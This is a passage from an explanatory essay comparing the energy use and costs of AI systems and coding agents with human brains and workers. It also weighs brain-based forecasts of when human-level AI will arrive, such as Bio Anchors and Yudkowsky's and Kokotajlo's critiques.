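An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running a command, reading the result and editing a file. At each step, the model has to take in everything that came before. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites figures for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context and produces only 247 new ones. The server caches most of its earlier work, so it processes only about 5,000 of the 68,000 from scratch, but reading the cache also takes energy.

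Luo and colleagues measured an agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, per task. The server drew 1,406 watts, about 70 times the brain's 20 watts, so a task took about 35 minutes. A brain would take 41.5 hours to use as much energy, and a whole human body, which runs on about 100 watts, would take 8.3 hours.

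They didn't time people on the same tasks. If a programmer needed an hour, the agent would have used 42 times as much energy as the programmer's brain (20 watt-hours) and eight times as much as the whole body (100 watt-hours).

This setup put the machine at a disadvantage, because the server ran one task at a time and its graphics chips sat mostly idle while commands ran. The agent used 58 joules per token it wrote, 63 times as much as the busy chat server. If sharing the server among many agents cut the energy per task tenfold, the task would use 83 watt-hours, which is a little less than the programmer's body uses in an hour but four times what the brain uses in that time.

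AI companies haven't published measurements for their own agents, so estimates for commercial services start from users' logs. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated that a median session with Anthropic's Claude Code uses 41 watt-hours and a working day uses 1,300. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used by a very long chat query and used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy between types of token.

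The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports higher figures in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather estimates that each prompt used 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. Cached context made up 96% of the tokens, and the model's output only 0.4%. Dividing the energy by the output alone gives about 47 joules per token, or 93 joules per word, which is 15 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure for a speaker.

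The table converts these figures into the time a person would take to use the same energy. If the person would need longer than that to do the work, the AI uses less energy.

| Work | Watt-hours | Brain at 20 W | Body at 100 W | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chat prompt | 0.24 | 43 seconds | 9 seconds | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | Bahi |
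| Median coding session | 41 | 2 hours | 25 minutes | Couch |
| One prompt to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Skeptical Science |
| SWE-bench task, run alone | 830 | 41.5 hours | 8.3 hours | Luo and colleagues |
| A developer's day with agents | 2,150 | 108 hours | 21.5 hours | Bahi |

The agent figures are much less certain than the one for chat. Bahi's estimate for a developer's day is the midpoint between Couch's and Hausfather's, so it describes only two people, both heavy users. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy it takes to read a cached token. Hausfather's range comes largely from assuming that it takes between 1 and 25% of the energy of a new token.

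In an eight-hour day, a developer's brain uses 160 watt-hours and the whole body uses 800. The agents' 2,150 watt-hours is 13 times the brain's use and 2.7 times the body's. These ratios don't account for how much the agents get done, which neither log records in hours of human work. Several agents running at once could do more in a day than one developer, in which case their energy use for the same work would be closer to a person's than the ratios suggest.

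Failed attempts add to the energy needed to complete a task correctly. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) therefore propose dividing the total energy by the number of correct results. In one test, a small model finished all 30 tasks but got none right, so its energy per success was undefined. Ranking models by energy per success instead of energy per task changed which model came first in 6 of 14 comparisons. The same correction applies to people, who also make mistakes and abandon tasks.

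### Writing a page and drawing a picture

The best-known comparison of people and AI on finished work uses carbon emissions. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

The estimate for a human writer uses Mark Twain's pace of about 300 words an hour, at which a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, and assigns the page 50 minutes' worth of the writer's annual emissions. The average American emits about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a page accounts for 1,400 grams. For a person in India, the figure is 180 grams. The estimate for a ChatGPT query is 2.2 grams, including 1.84 grams for its share of training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that users sent 10 million queries a day.

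In *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, published by the International Society for Industrial Ecology, Stefan Pauliuk objected mainly to the human figure, because a person's annual emissions include holidays, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He also argued that a human page and an AI page may differ in quality, and that people often generate many AI drafts before they use one. He still expected AI to emit much less per unit of text. Tomlinson had already defended the work against critics of an earlier version, telling UC Irvine (2023) that nothing had shown the core analysis to be incorrect.

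Pauliuk's main objection is right and greatly changes the size of the result. At the emissions rate Tomlinson and colleagues used for training, 2.2 grams corresponds to about 5 watt-hours. A brain uses 17 watt-hours in 50 minutes, and their 75-watt laptop uses 62. The AI query takes about a third of the brain's energy and a twelfth of the laptop's, rather than a thousandth. Three or four drafts would use as much energy as the writer's brain.

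Newer systems use less energy. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from Epoch AI, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, generating 28 drafts would take as much energy as the brain uses to write one page.

Writers' bodies use 100 watts whether or not they are writing, so having an AI write the page instead saves only the energy used by the laptop and perhaps the office.

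In programming, however, AI can have a larger carbon footprint than a person. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) compares people in programming contests with people using a language model. The AI-assisted approach had 20 to 44 times the carbon footprint of the manual one. For half of the tasks, the model could not produce a full solution, so a person had to add what was missing. Even if a single query uses little energy, it doesn't replace human work when a person still has to finish the job.

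### Adding the energy of learning

These comparisons mostly leave out how the person and the machine acquired their skills. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the human side from the power of the whole body over 25 years:

25 years × 8,766 hours × 100 watts ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes about that much energy. Larger models take far more. In 2020, Markovic and colleagues compared the 1 megawatt-hour used to train a language model with six years of a brain's energy use. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, as much as 59 people use in 25 years.

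Ostrovsky estimates that recent training runs use about 10^26 FLOPs. At the H100 chip's rated efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule, a run would use 20 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as about 900 human upbringings. A real run on those chips uses more, because they don't reach their rated speed and the data centre needs cooling. Companies also use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

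However, a trained model can serve many people at once, so its training energy can be spread over far more work than the energy of one person's education. If that person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 22 megawatt-hours come to about 275 watt-hours per hour of work, many times the 20 that the brain uses in that hour. If users send a model a billion messages a day for a year, 20 gigawatt-hours of training comes to 0.055 watt-hours per message. Even four times that, to allow for other research, would be less than the energy used to answer the median Gemini prompt. If the model answered only a million messages before its owner replaced it, the training would come to 20,000 watt-hours per message.

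The result also depends on what counts as the energy of raising a person. The 100 watts covers only food energy, not homes, schools, transport or the energy used to grow the food. Tomlinson and colleagues use a figure of 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for an American, which comes to 375 tonnes over 25 years. They put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tonnes. By this broader measure, training GPT-3 was equivalent to about one and a half upbringings, not 59.

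Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants the comparison to include the energy used to train a human. In February 2026, he said this takes 20 years of food as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He thought AI had "probably" caught up with humans if we compare only the energy used to answer a question after training. The measurements support this for ordinary chat, but not for an agent that uses 150 watt-hours on something a person could do in an hour.

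If we include evolution and assume each of those 100 billion people used 22 megawatt-hours, the human total is about 100 million times the 20 gigawatt-hours of a large training run. But everyone alive shares that inheritance, just as a model's users share its training. Divided among 8 billion people, the total is about 270 megawatt-hours each, or the energy of 12 more upbringings.

It is also hard to justify counting the energy used by earlier generations toward a person's skills but not toward an AI's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people designed the models and the chips they run on.

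## Does energy decide whether AI is cheaper than human labour?

A machine can use far more energy than a brain and still be cheaper than a worker, because electricity costs so little compared with wages. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the point with a machine that draws 10,000 times the brain's power:

20 watts × 10,000 = 200 kilowatts

200 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $20 an hour

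Byrnes originally wrote that this electricity would cost less than the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25 an hour. That is true if the brain uses 12 watts, as Byrnes had assumed, but not if it uses 20. After a reader objected, Byrnes lowered the multiple to 1,000, which cuts the cost to $2 an hour. Even at the original multiple, the electricity would cost less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's threshold of $25 an hour.

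### What an hour of computing costs

The price of computing also has to cover the chips, the building and the owner's profit. In the 2023 figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needs account for only about $0.10 of its $2.50 hourly price, and half of that powers the chip itself. If the chip cost $35,000, the middle of their price range, and lasted three years, the $2.50 would break down as follows:

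| Part of the price | Dollars per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chip | 1.33 | 53% |
| Electricity for the chip | 0.05 | 2% |
| Electricity for cooling and other equipment | 0.05 | 2% |
| Other hardware, building, staff, interest and profit | 1.07 | 43% |

The last row is the remainder, so it depends on how long the chip lasts. If the chip lasted five years, it would cost $0.80 an hour and the remainder would be $1.60. Electricity would be 4% of the price in both cases.

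Paying more for electricity makes little difference. At the American household price of about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $0.25 an hour. The price would have to reach $1.71 per kilowatt-hour, more than nine times that price, before electricity cost as much as everything else combined. A cheaper rental raises electricity's share, but that share is still only 9% when the rental is $1.50 an hour and electricity is ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

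Byrnes's 200-kilowatt machine looks much less affordable when the cost of hardware is included. That much power runs about 143 H100s, which would rent for $357 an hour. For $25 an hour, a buyer could rent ten H100s, which draw 14 kilowatts, or 700 times as much as a brain. At these prices, an AI could cost the same as human labour while using up to 700 times the brain's power. Above that level, it would cost more than human labour, mainly because of its chips.

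### When electricity would matter more

Electricity would become a larger part of the cost if chips got cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* asked whether electricity could eventually become the largest part. Cannell expected its share to grow, either because chips become cheaper to make or because progress in chip design slows. Slower progress would let owners keep old chips running for longer and spread the purchase price over more hours.

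The other costs of an H100-hour add up to $2.40, so they would have to fall 24-fold to match the cost of electricity. The whole hour would then cost only $0.20. Electricity would make up half of that, but only because the other costs had fallen, which would hardly help a human worker compete. Electricity sets a minimum price of about ten cents an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s at the H100's efficiency.

That minimum matters only if human-level AI needs a great deal of computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 an hour pays for enough electricity to run H100s at a combined 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's main range for the brain. For any figure in that range, the electricity would cost less than $25 an hour.

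But if AI needed 10^21 FLOP/s, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, energy would decide whether it could compete with people, even if the chips were free. That much computing would take a million H100s, which would use $140,000 of electricity an hour at the same electricity price. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit for conventional chips, the bill would fall to about $680 with 16-bit numbers and about $42 with 4-bit ones, still more than the worker's $25.

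### How many systems the power supply can run

Even if AI is cheap per hour, there may not be enough electricity to run it on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore treat producing chips and power as a separate problem from running costs. They think manufacturing would be easy if AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, and nearly impossible to finance if it needed a billion. They are less sure how much computing and power AI will need than how long the factories and power plants will take to build.

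The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures correspond to average power of 47 and 108 gigawatts.

If one H100 could do a person's work at the same speed, 24 million of them running all 168 hours of the week could do the work of 100 million people who each work 40 hours. They would draw 33 gigawatts, about 70% of what all data centres used in 2024. If each worker's job took ten H100s, the most that $25 an hour can rent, they would draw 330 gigawatts, three times what data centres are projected to use in 2030. Each system would still cost no more than the worker, but most of them couldn't run until someone built more power plants.

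A shortage of power could also raise the price of AI without much change in the electricity bill. If few data centres can get a grid connection, those that have one can charge more for the use of their chips. If an H100 did $25 worth of work an hour and had $2.40 of other hourly costs, it would break even with electricity at $16 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 90 times the household price. AI companies could therefore outbid most other users of electricity, although new power plants would still take time to build. Byrnes expects the world to run out of chips before it runs out of electricity, because solar cells are much easier to make than chips.

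More efficient AI may not reduce total demand for power. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares falling AI prices to James Watt's improvements to the steam engine, and argues that each tenfold fall in cost increases use more than tenfold. It puts inference at 60 to 70% of AI's electricity use in 2024, up from about a third in 2023. The comparison is suggestive, but total energy use rises only while use of AI grows faster than the energy per token falls, which need not continue.

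### The price of an hour of human work

The price of renting a chip for an hour differs from the price of an hour's work. The research group METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart of time horizons at different budgets to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. For example, if an agent has a two-hour horizon on a $10 budget, it costs $5 an hour.

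Ord found that a human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. At the budgets where they gave the best value, agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which might make agents too expensive to use when they first became capable of a task. Ord warned, however, that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of an older model, o1, and that the true figures could be several times lower.

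A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, uses METR's records of individual tasks and reaches the opposite conclusion. It multiplies the tokens used in each successful attempt by their price, then divides the result by the cost of a person doing the same task. For tasks near an agent's time horizon, recent agents cost about 3% as much as people, and this ratio has not trended upward. Limiting spending to a quarter or even a thirty-second of the human cost hardly slows progress, and time horizons still double every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

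The two analyses differ so much because a budget is a maximum, and most tasks don't use all of it. METR calculates a time horizon from an agent's results on tasks of many lengths, so occasional successes on four-hour tasks can raise the horizon to an hour and a half. The budget has to cover those four-hour tasks, but Ord's method divides it by the shorter horizon, which makes the hourly cost look high. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its median cost when it completed a task of that length was $1.29.

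The reply is more convincing on what agents usually cost, because it counts what each attempt used. But its figure of 3% of the human cost is probably too low for ordinary work, since agents tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheapest for them. Including failed attempts raises the cost noticeably for some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but has little effect on most others. Even if the true ratio were ten times higher, agents would cost less than a third as much as people.

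Checking an AI agent's work can cost more than producing it. If an engineer costs $120 an hour and the agent costs 3% of that, an attempt at a one-hour task costs $3.60. If half of all attempts fail, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first (an optimistic assumption), the average success takes two attempts and costs $7.20. An engineer who spends 15 minutes checking each attempt adds $60, for a total of about $67. If each check takes half an hour, the total is about $127, more than the engineer would have cost to do the task. If electricity is 4% of the agent's price, making it free would save about 30 cents.

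Office work shows how much the comparison depends on whose wages are used. *Agent经济学拐点*, a Chinese news article by Zhao, reports estimates by Fabrizio Serafini of the venture-capital firm a16z. An agent that operates a computer costs $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for an outsourced worker in India and $30 to $45 for a back-office employee in the United States. The agent is clearly cheaper than the American employee, but its full range of $3 to $15 overlaps with the Indian worker's $8 to $15. The best agent also failed 15 of every 100 tasks in a standard test of computer use, and Serafini warned that many business processes need every step to be right. His cost figures are an investor's estimates and exclude the cost of dealing with failures.

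### Cheaper answers and larger bills

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token. The cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The number of tokens matters as well as the price, because a reasoning model can cost less per token than an older model but use many more tokens.

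Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in AI prices. To separate out the other causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their hosts' profit margins low. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that better algorithms cut the price by about a factor of three a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the hardware effect as a factor of about 1.3 a year, and energy efficiency accounts for only part of that. An AI can therefore become much cheaper than a person by needing fewer operations, even if each operation uses as much energy as before.

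Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and did more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. Buyers who always want the best model may therefore pay more each year, even though last year's level of ability now costs much less.

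Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that leading AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay for a day's work from about 24 engineers at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. Agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI figures in the same article, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software. Whether the $23,000 is good value depends on how much usable work the researchers get for it.

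### Rewriting GitHub's Copilot

GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot assistant in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and that the rewrite took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said it took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that without agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

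Toub didn't give the team's cost, but suppose it had five engineers who each worked 2,000 hours a year at $120 an hour:

team: 5 × 2,000 × $120 = $1.2 million a year, or $1.2 to $2.4 million in total

agents: $120,000 + 120 hours × $120 ≈ $134,000

On these assumptions, the agents cost 6 to 11% as much as the team. However, the $134,000 excludes the work of Toub's teammates, who reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the program to other languages (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). If three of them spent half their time on this for the project's 14.5 weeks, their work would add about $104,000 and bring the total to 10 to 20% of the team's cost.

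No human read all the new code. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, reading 800,000 would take 2,000 hours and cost $240,000, twice the token bill. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub relied on automated tests as well as human review and merged the work in 128 batches. The cost of any errors that got through will appear only later.

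The saving is also partly hypothetical. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents, so GitHub would probably not have paid a team to do it. His estimate of a year or two is a judgement about a project that never happened, and his employer sells the tool he used.

Rewriting a program is unusually well suited to agents because they can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Engineer's Codex adds that they can still miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, and that designing something new is harder because it often has no clear test of success. In a similar project, agents rewrote the Bun programming toolkit's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. Willison (2026) gives an estimate of $165,000 for the tokens, or 31 cents a line, compared with 15 cents a line for GitHub's project.

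The GitHub project also shows how little the price depends on energy use. If electricity made up 4% of the token bill, as in the H100 example, it cost $4,800, enough for about 69,000 kilowatt-hours at seven cents each. The brains of five engineers would use 200 kilowatt-hours in a year of work, or 400 in two. The agents would then have used roughly 170 to 340 times as much energy as the engineers' brains, while costing a fraction of the engineers' wages. The true ratio may be lower, since the token price also covers the AI company's profit and other expenses.

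### Paying for work that isn't good enough

These comparisons hold only when the AI's work is acceptable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

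A client who tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails pays, on average,

cost = a + c + (1 − p) × h

where a is the price of the AI's attempt, c is the cost of checking it, h is the freelancer's fee and p is the chance that the AI succeeds. Suppose the attempt costs $5, checking costs $20 and the freelancer charges $200:

| Success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| Freelancer only | $200 |
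| 2.5% | $220 |
| 21% | $183 |
| 41.3% | $142 |

At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first makes the average project more expensive, even though an attempt costs a fortieth of the freelancer's fee. This would be true even if the attempt were free, because the client would still spend $20 on checking and need the freelancer 39 times out of 40. The AI saves money only when its success rate, p, is greater than (a + c) / h, which is the cost of an attempt plus checking, divided by the freelancer's fee. In this example, that threshold is 12.5%.

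The success rate is an average over many kinds of project, and a client may know which kinds the AI does well. A client who could tell in advance which projects would succeed would have saved money even with the best agent of October 2025, but only on one project in 40.

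## Does the brain's energy use show how much computing intelligence needs?

Anyone can now measure an AI system's cost and success rate. Moravec and Kurzweil had no such systems, so they used the brain as their reference. Estimating how much computing a machine needs from the brain's 20 watts requires two inferences, first from the brain's power use to the number of operations it performs, and then from that number to the number a machine would need.

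The brain's power use puts few limits on how many operations it could be performing. Estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s are all consistent with 20 watts, and the Landauer bound rules out only far higher figures. Most of the debate is about whether a machine would need as many operations as a brain.

### The case for the yardstick

Brains prove that some amount of computing is enough for human intelligence. Reproducing it with that much hardware is physically possible, but someone who has the hardware may not know how.

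In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast known as Bio Anchors on this idea. Cotra estimated how large an artificial network would have to be to match a brain, how much computing it would take to train, and when somebody could afford that much. The median date was about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, values the forecast as a bound in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). He accepts that developers almost certainly won't build AI in the way the calculation assumes, and that it leaves out obstacles such as finding suitable training data. But on Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of AI transforming the economy by then at 50%.

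Forecasters can also track computing. *On AI and Compute* (2019) treats a system's capability as its computing multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. It calls computing "a good yardstick", partly because it is the easiest of these to measure.

Events since 2020 give this some support. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that AI's improvement came largely from giant data centres, and that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. The big error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency instead tripled each year. Combined with 3.6-fold yearly growth in computing, this equalled a 10.7-fold increase in computing each year, about three times what Cotra had expected. When John Crox put the observed rates into an updated version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved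 to 2030.

This is only partial support, because many people now find the date implied by a brain-sized target plausible, but it hasn't been proved correct. The size of the error also shows how much software matters. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance, they need about 1/700 as much after six years, so a fixed estimate based on the brain would soon be out of date.

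Karnofsky also argues that a rough anchor is better than none. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive with them, by about 2010. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* calls a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive for a technology with no roadmap, because most people assumed that nothing of the kind was close. The hardware arrived early, when Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. If Karnofsky's median date when he wrote, about 2060, is right, Moravec was 40 to 50 years too early. Moravec's forecast may still have been better than ignoring the question, but that is a weak standard.

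### Why not predict from watts?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the brain's power consumption to argue against using biological measurements to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote the piece as an imaginary debate with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. "The human brain consumes around 20 watts of power," he tells one of them, and asks whether human-level AI should therefore arrive when technology can supply a computer with 20 watts. Nobody would accept this, because engineers could supply 20 watts long before they had computers.

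Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines can't be compared by power use because "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain uses energy to pump ions and a chip uses it to switch transistors, so equal power is no evidence of equal ability. Brains and machines also use operations differently, so he argues that if matching the brain's consumption were a good way to predict AI, it should work as well for watts as for FLOP/s. Comparing watts looks sillier only because we know more about how each uses energy. Nobody knows in detail how the brain uses its operations or how a future AI would use its own, and this ignorance gives us no reason to expect the two to match.

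In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. The brain provides one data point on how much computing a mind needs, but evolution built it by methods very different from those of human engineers.

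Karnofsky replies that he would take power seriously as an anchor if it were related to AI's abilities as computing is. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for calculation, and show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power. There would have to be no better measure, but the number of operations is a better one, because extra power is mainly used to do more of them. He also thinks engineers are more likely to match the brain's efficient use of operations, which depends on software, than its efficient use of energy, which depends on hardware.

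Computing is a better measure than watts because a less efficient chip running the same program gives the same answers and just uses more electricity, whereas a model with more computing usually gives better answers. But researchers have measured that improvement only in machines. Their results show how much a certain type of model gains from more computing, but not how much it would need to match a person. Yudkowsky's objection therefore rules out watts as a measure and somewhat weakens the case for FLOP/s.

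Yudkowsky also denied that Cotra's calculation gave even a soft upper limit on the computing required, because the assumed design might not work at any size. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's architecture would stall at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten judges that by 2026 the scaling trends had mostly held and no new paradigm had replaced them. This counts against his suspicion, but not conclusively, because around 2024 developers also began letting models reason at length before answering.

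Yudkowsky concedes one inconsistency in the debate, because a brain-based estimate that is predictably too high must be some sort of upper limit. He concludes that the estimate provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and he expects AI to come sooner for other reasons.

### Does a machine need all those neural firings?

Sandberg disputed both Krauss's arithmetic and the assumption behind it. He argues that an AI built from scratch may only have to process higher-level representations "rather than billions of neural firings". His example is sorting or adding up a list of a thousand numbers, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. In that hour the person's brain uses 72,000 joules. An H100 at full speed uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so a thousand additions take 7 × 10^-10 joules, about a hundred-trillionth of what the brain uses. Even if the rest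 of the computer made the total energy a million times larger, the brain would still use about a hundred million times as much.

Yudkowsky also expects faster hardware to reduce the computation needed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 consecutive steps into a quick act of perception. It makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their steps in turn, but a thousand slow processors often can't match a fast one, because many calculations need the result of one step before starting the next. Some of the brain's operations may exist only to get around the slowness of neurons. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), suspects that the entire cerebellum, which has at least half of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow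 signals.

Arithmetic is an easy case for Sandberg, since evolution hardly selected people for adding long lists. The brain may be much harder to beat at seeing, moving and dealing with other people, which evolution did select for. Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to become far more efficient than the brain, because evolution barely selected for programming and inventing. The other expects AI to lag for a long time, because evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers would have to reproduce.

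Byrnes mostly rejects both. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computing needed, and a small team could probably find the necessary design by trial and error. The larger reduction would come from doing what neurons do without simulating them. Byrnes compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. An exact imitation needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the console, but less exact versions ran the games well on 25-megahertz computers.

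On this basis, Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running human-level AI. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from 2023 would be enough, once researchers had known how to build such an AI for a few years. This is a judgement about an algorithm nobody had written, and he chose some of the factors behind it without a detailed argument.

### Birds and aeroplanes

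Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the brain's efficiency, arguing that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so intricate and we understand it so little. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), calls this "almost zero evidence that building TAI [transformative AI] will be difficult".

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that evolution would have made the brain efficient whether or not a cruder design could also work. Even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI, he writes, "my brain would still look the way it does". An animal with a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy to run it, would move less easily and might not survive birth. It couldn't compensate with a much longer childhood, because it would be more likely to die before having offspring. Engineers don't face these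 limits, and electricity for ten times the brain's power would cost about two cents an hour.

Kokotajlo uses aeroplanes as a precedent. Birds use much less energy than planes, can soar without flapping and can take off from almost anywhere, and in 1900 nobody fully understood how they did it. Planes worked without most of these abilities. Kokotajlo guessed that the important variable was an engine's power relative to its weight, and an assistant then collected data on historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure.

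In this example, matching birds in power per kilogram was a good sign that flight was near, but matching their energy efficiency was unnecessary. Kokotajlo thinks the equivalent variables for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training. If so, brain-sized hardware would be a meaningful milestone even if it used far more than 20 watts. He calls the flight example weak evidence because it is a single case. He also chose the variable a century after the Wright brothers flew, whereas AI forecasters have to choose theirs in advance.

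Kokotajlo allows that a particular feature of the brain could still be an obstacle, but someone would have to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon reproduce it. His best candidate is the ability to learn from little data, because a system that has to make a million mistakes before it can manage a company will never get the chance to make them.

### Hardware without software

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s depends on having "the right software, which may be very hard to create". The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku shows how much that condition matters. In 2020 it cost about $1 billion and did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for 400 brains by that estimate, but nobody could make it do the job of one office worker.

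Learning takes more computing than running a trained mind, as defenders of the yardstick can point out. Even so, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs only about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, which the supercomputer Fugaku could have done in a month. Either researchers lacked a learning method as efficient as a person's, or 10^15 FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the brain.

Training makes hardware more useful than it was when Moravec began, because it turns computing and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 5 million games. But the brain is a poor guide to how much training a machine needs. A person's brain does about 20 times as much computing by age 20 as it does in one year of adult work. Byrnes cites Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million.

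### Bigger brains

A brain's total energy use is not a good measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron is nearly constant across six species, so a brain's total mainly reflects how many neurons it has. It doesn't show how those neurons connect or what the animal has learned, so the animals whose brains use the most energy aren't necessarily the cleverest.

In a later study, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human number. At the human rate of energy use per neuron, an elephant's brain would use about 60 watts. The true figure may be lower, because the six species didn't include elephants and nearly 98% of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny. Elephants have good memories and complex social lives, but they lack human abilities such as writing software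 and proving theorems.

In the cortex alone, humans have more neurons than elephants, about 16 billion compared with 5.6 billion. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has even more, at 37 billion, although they used a different counting method.

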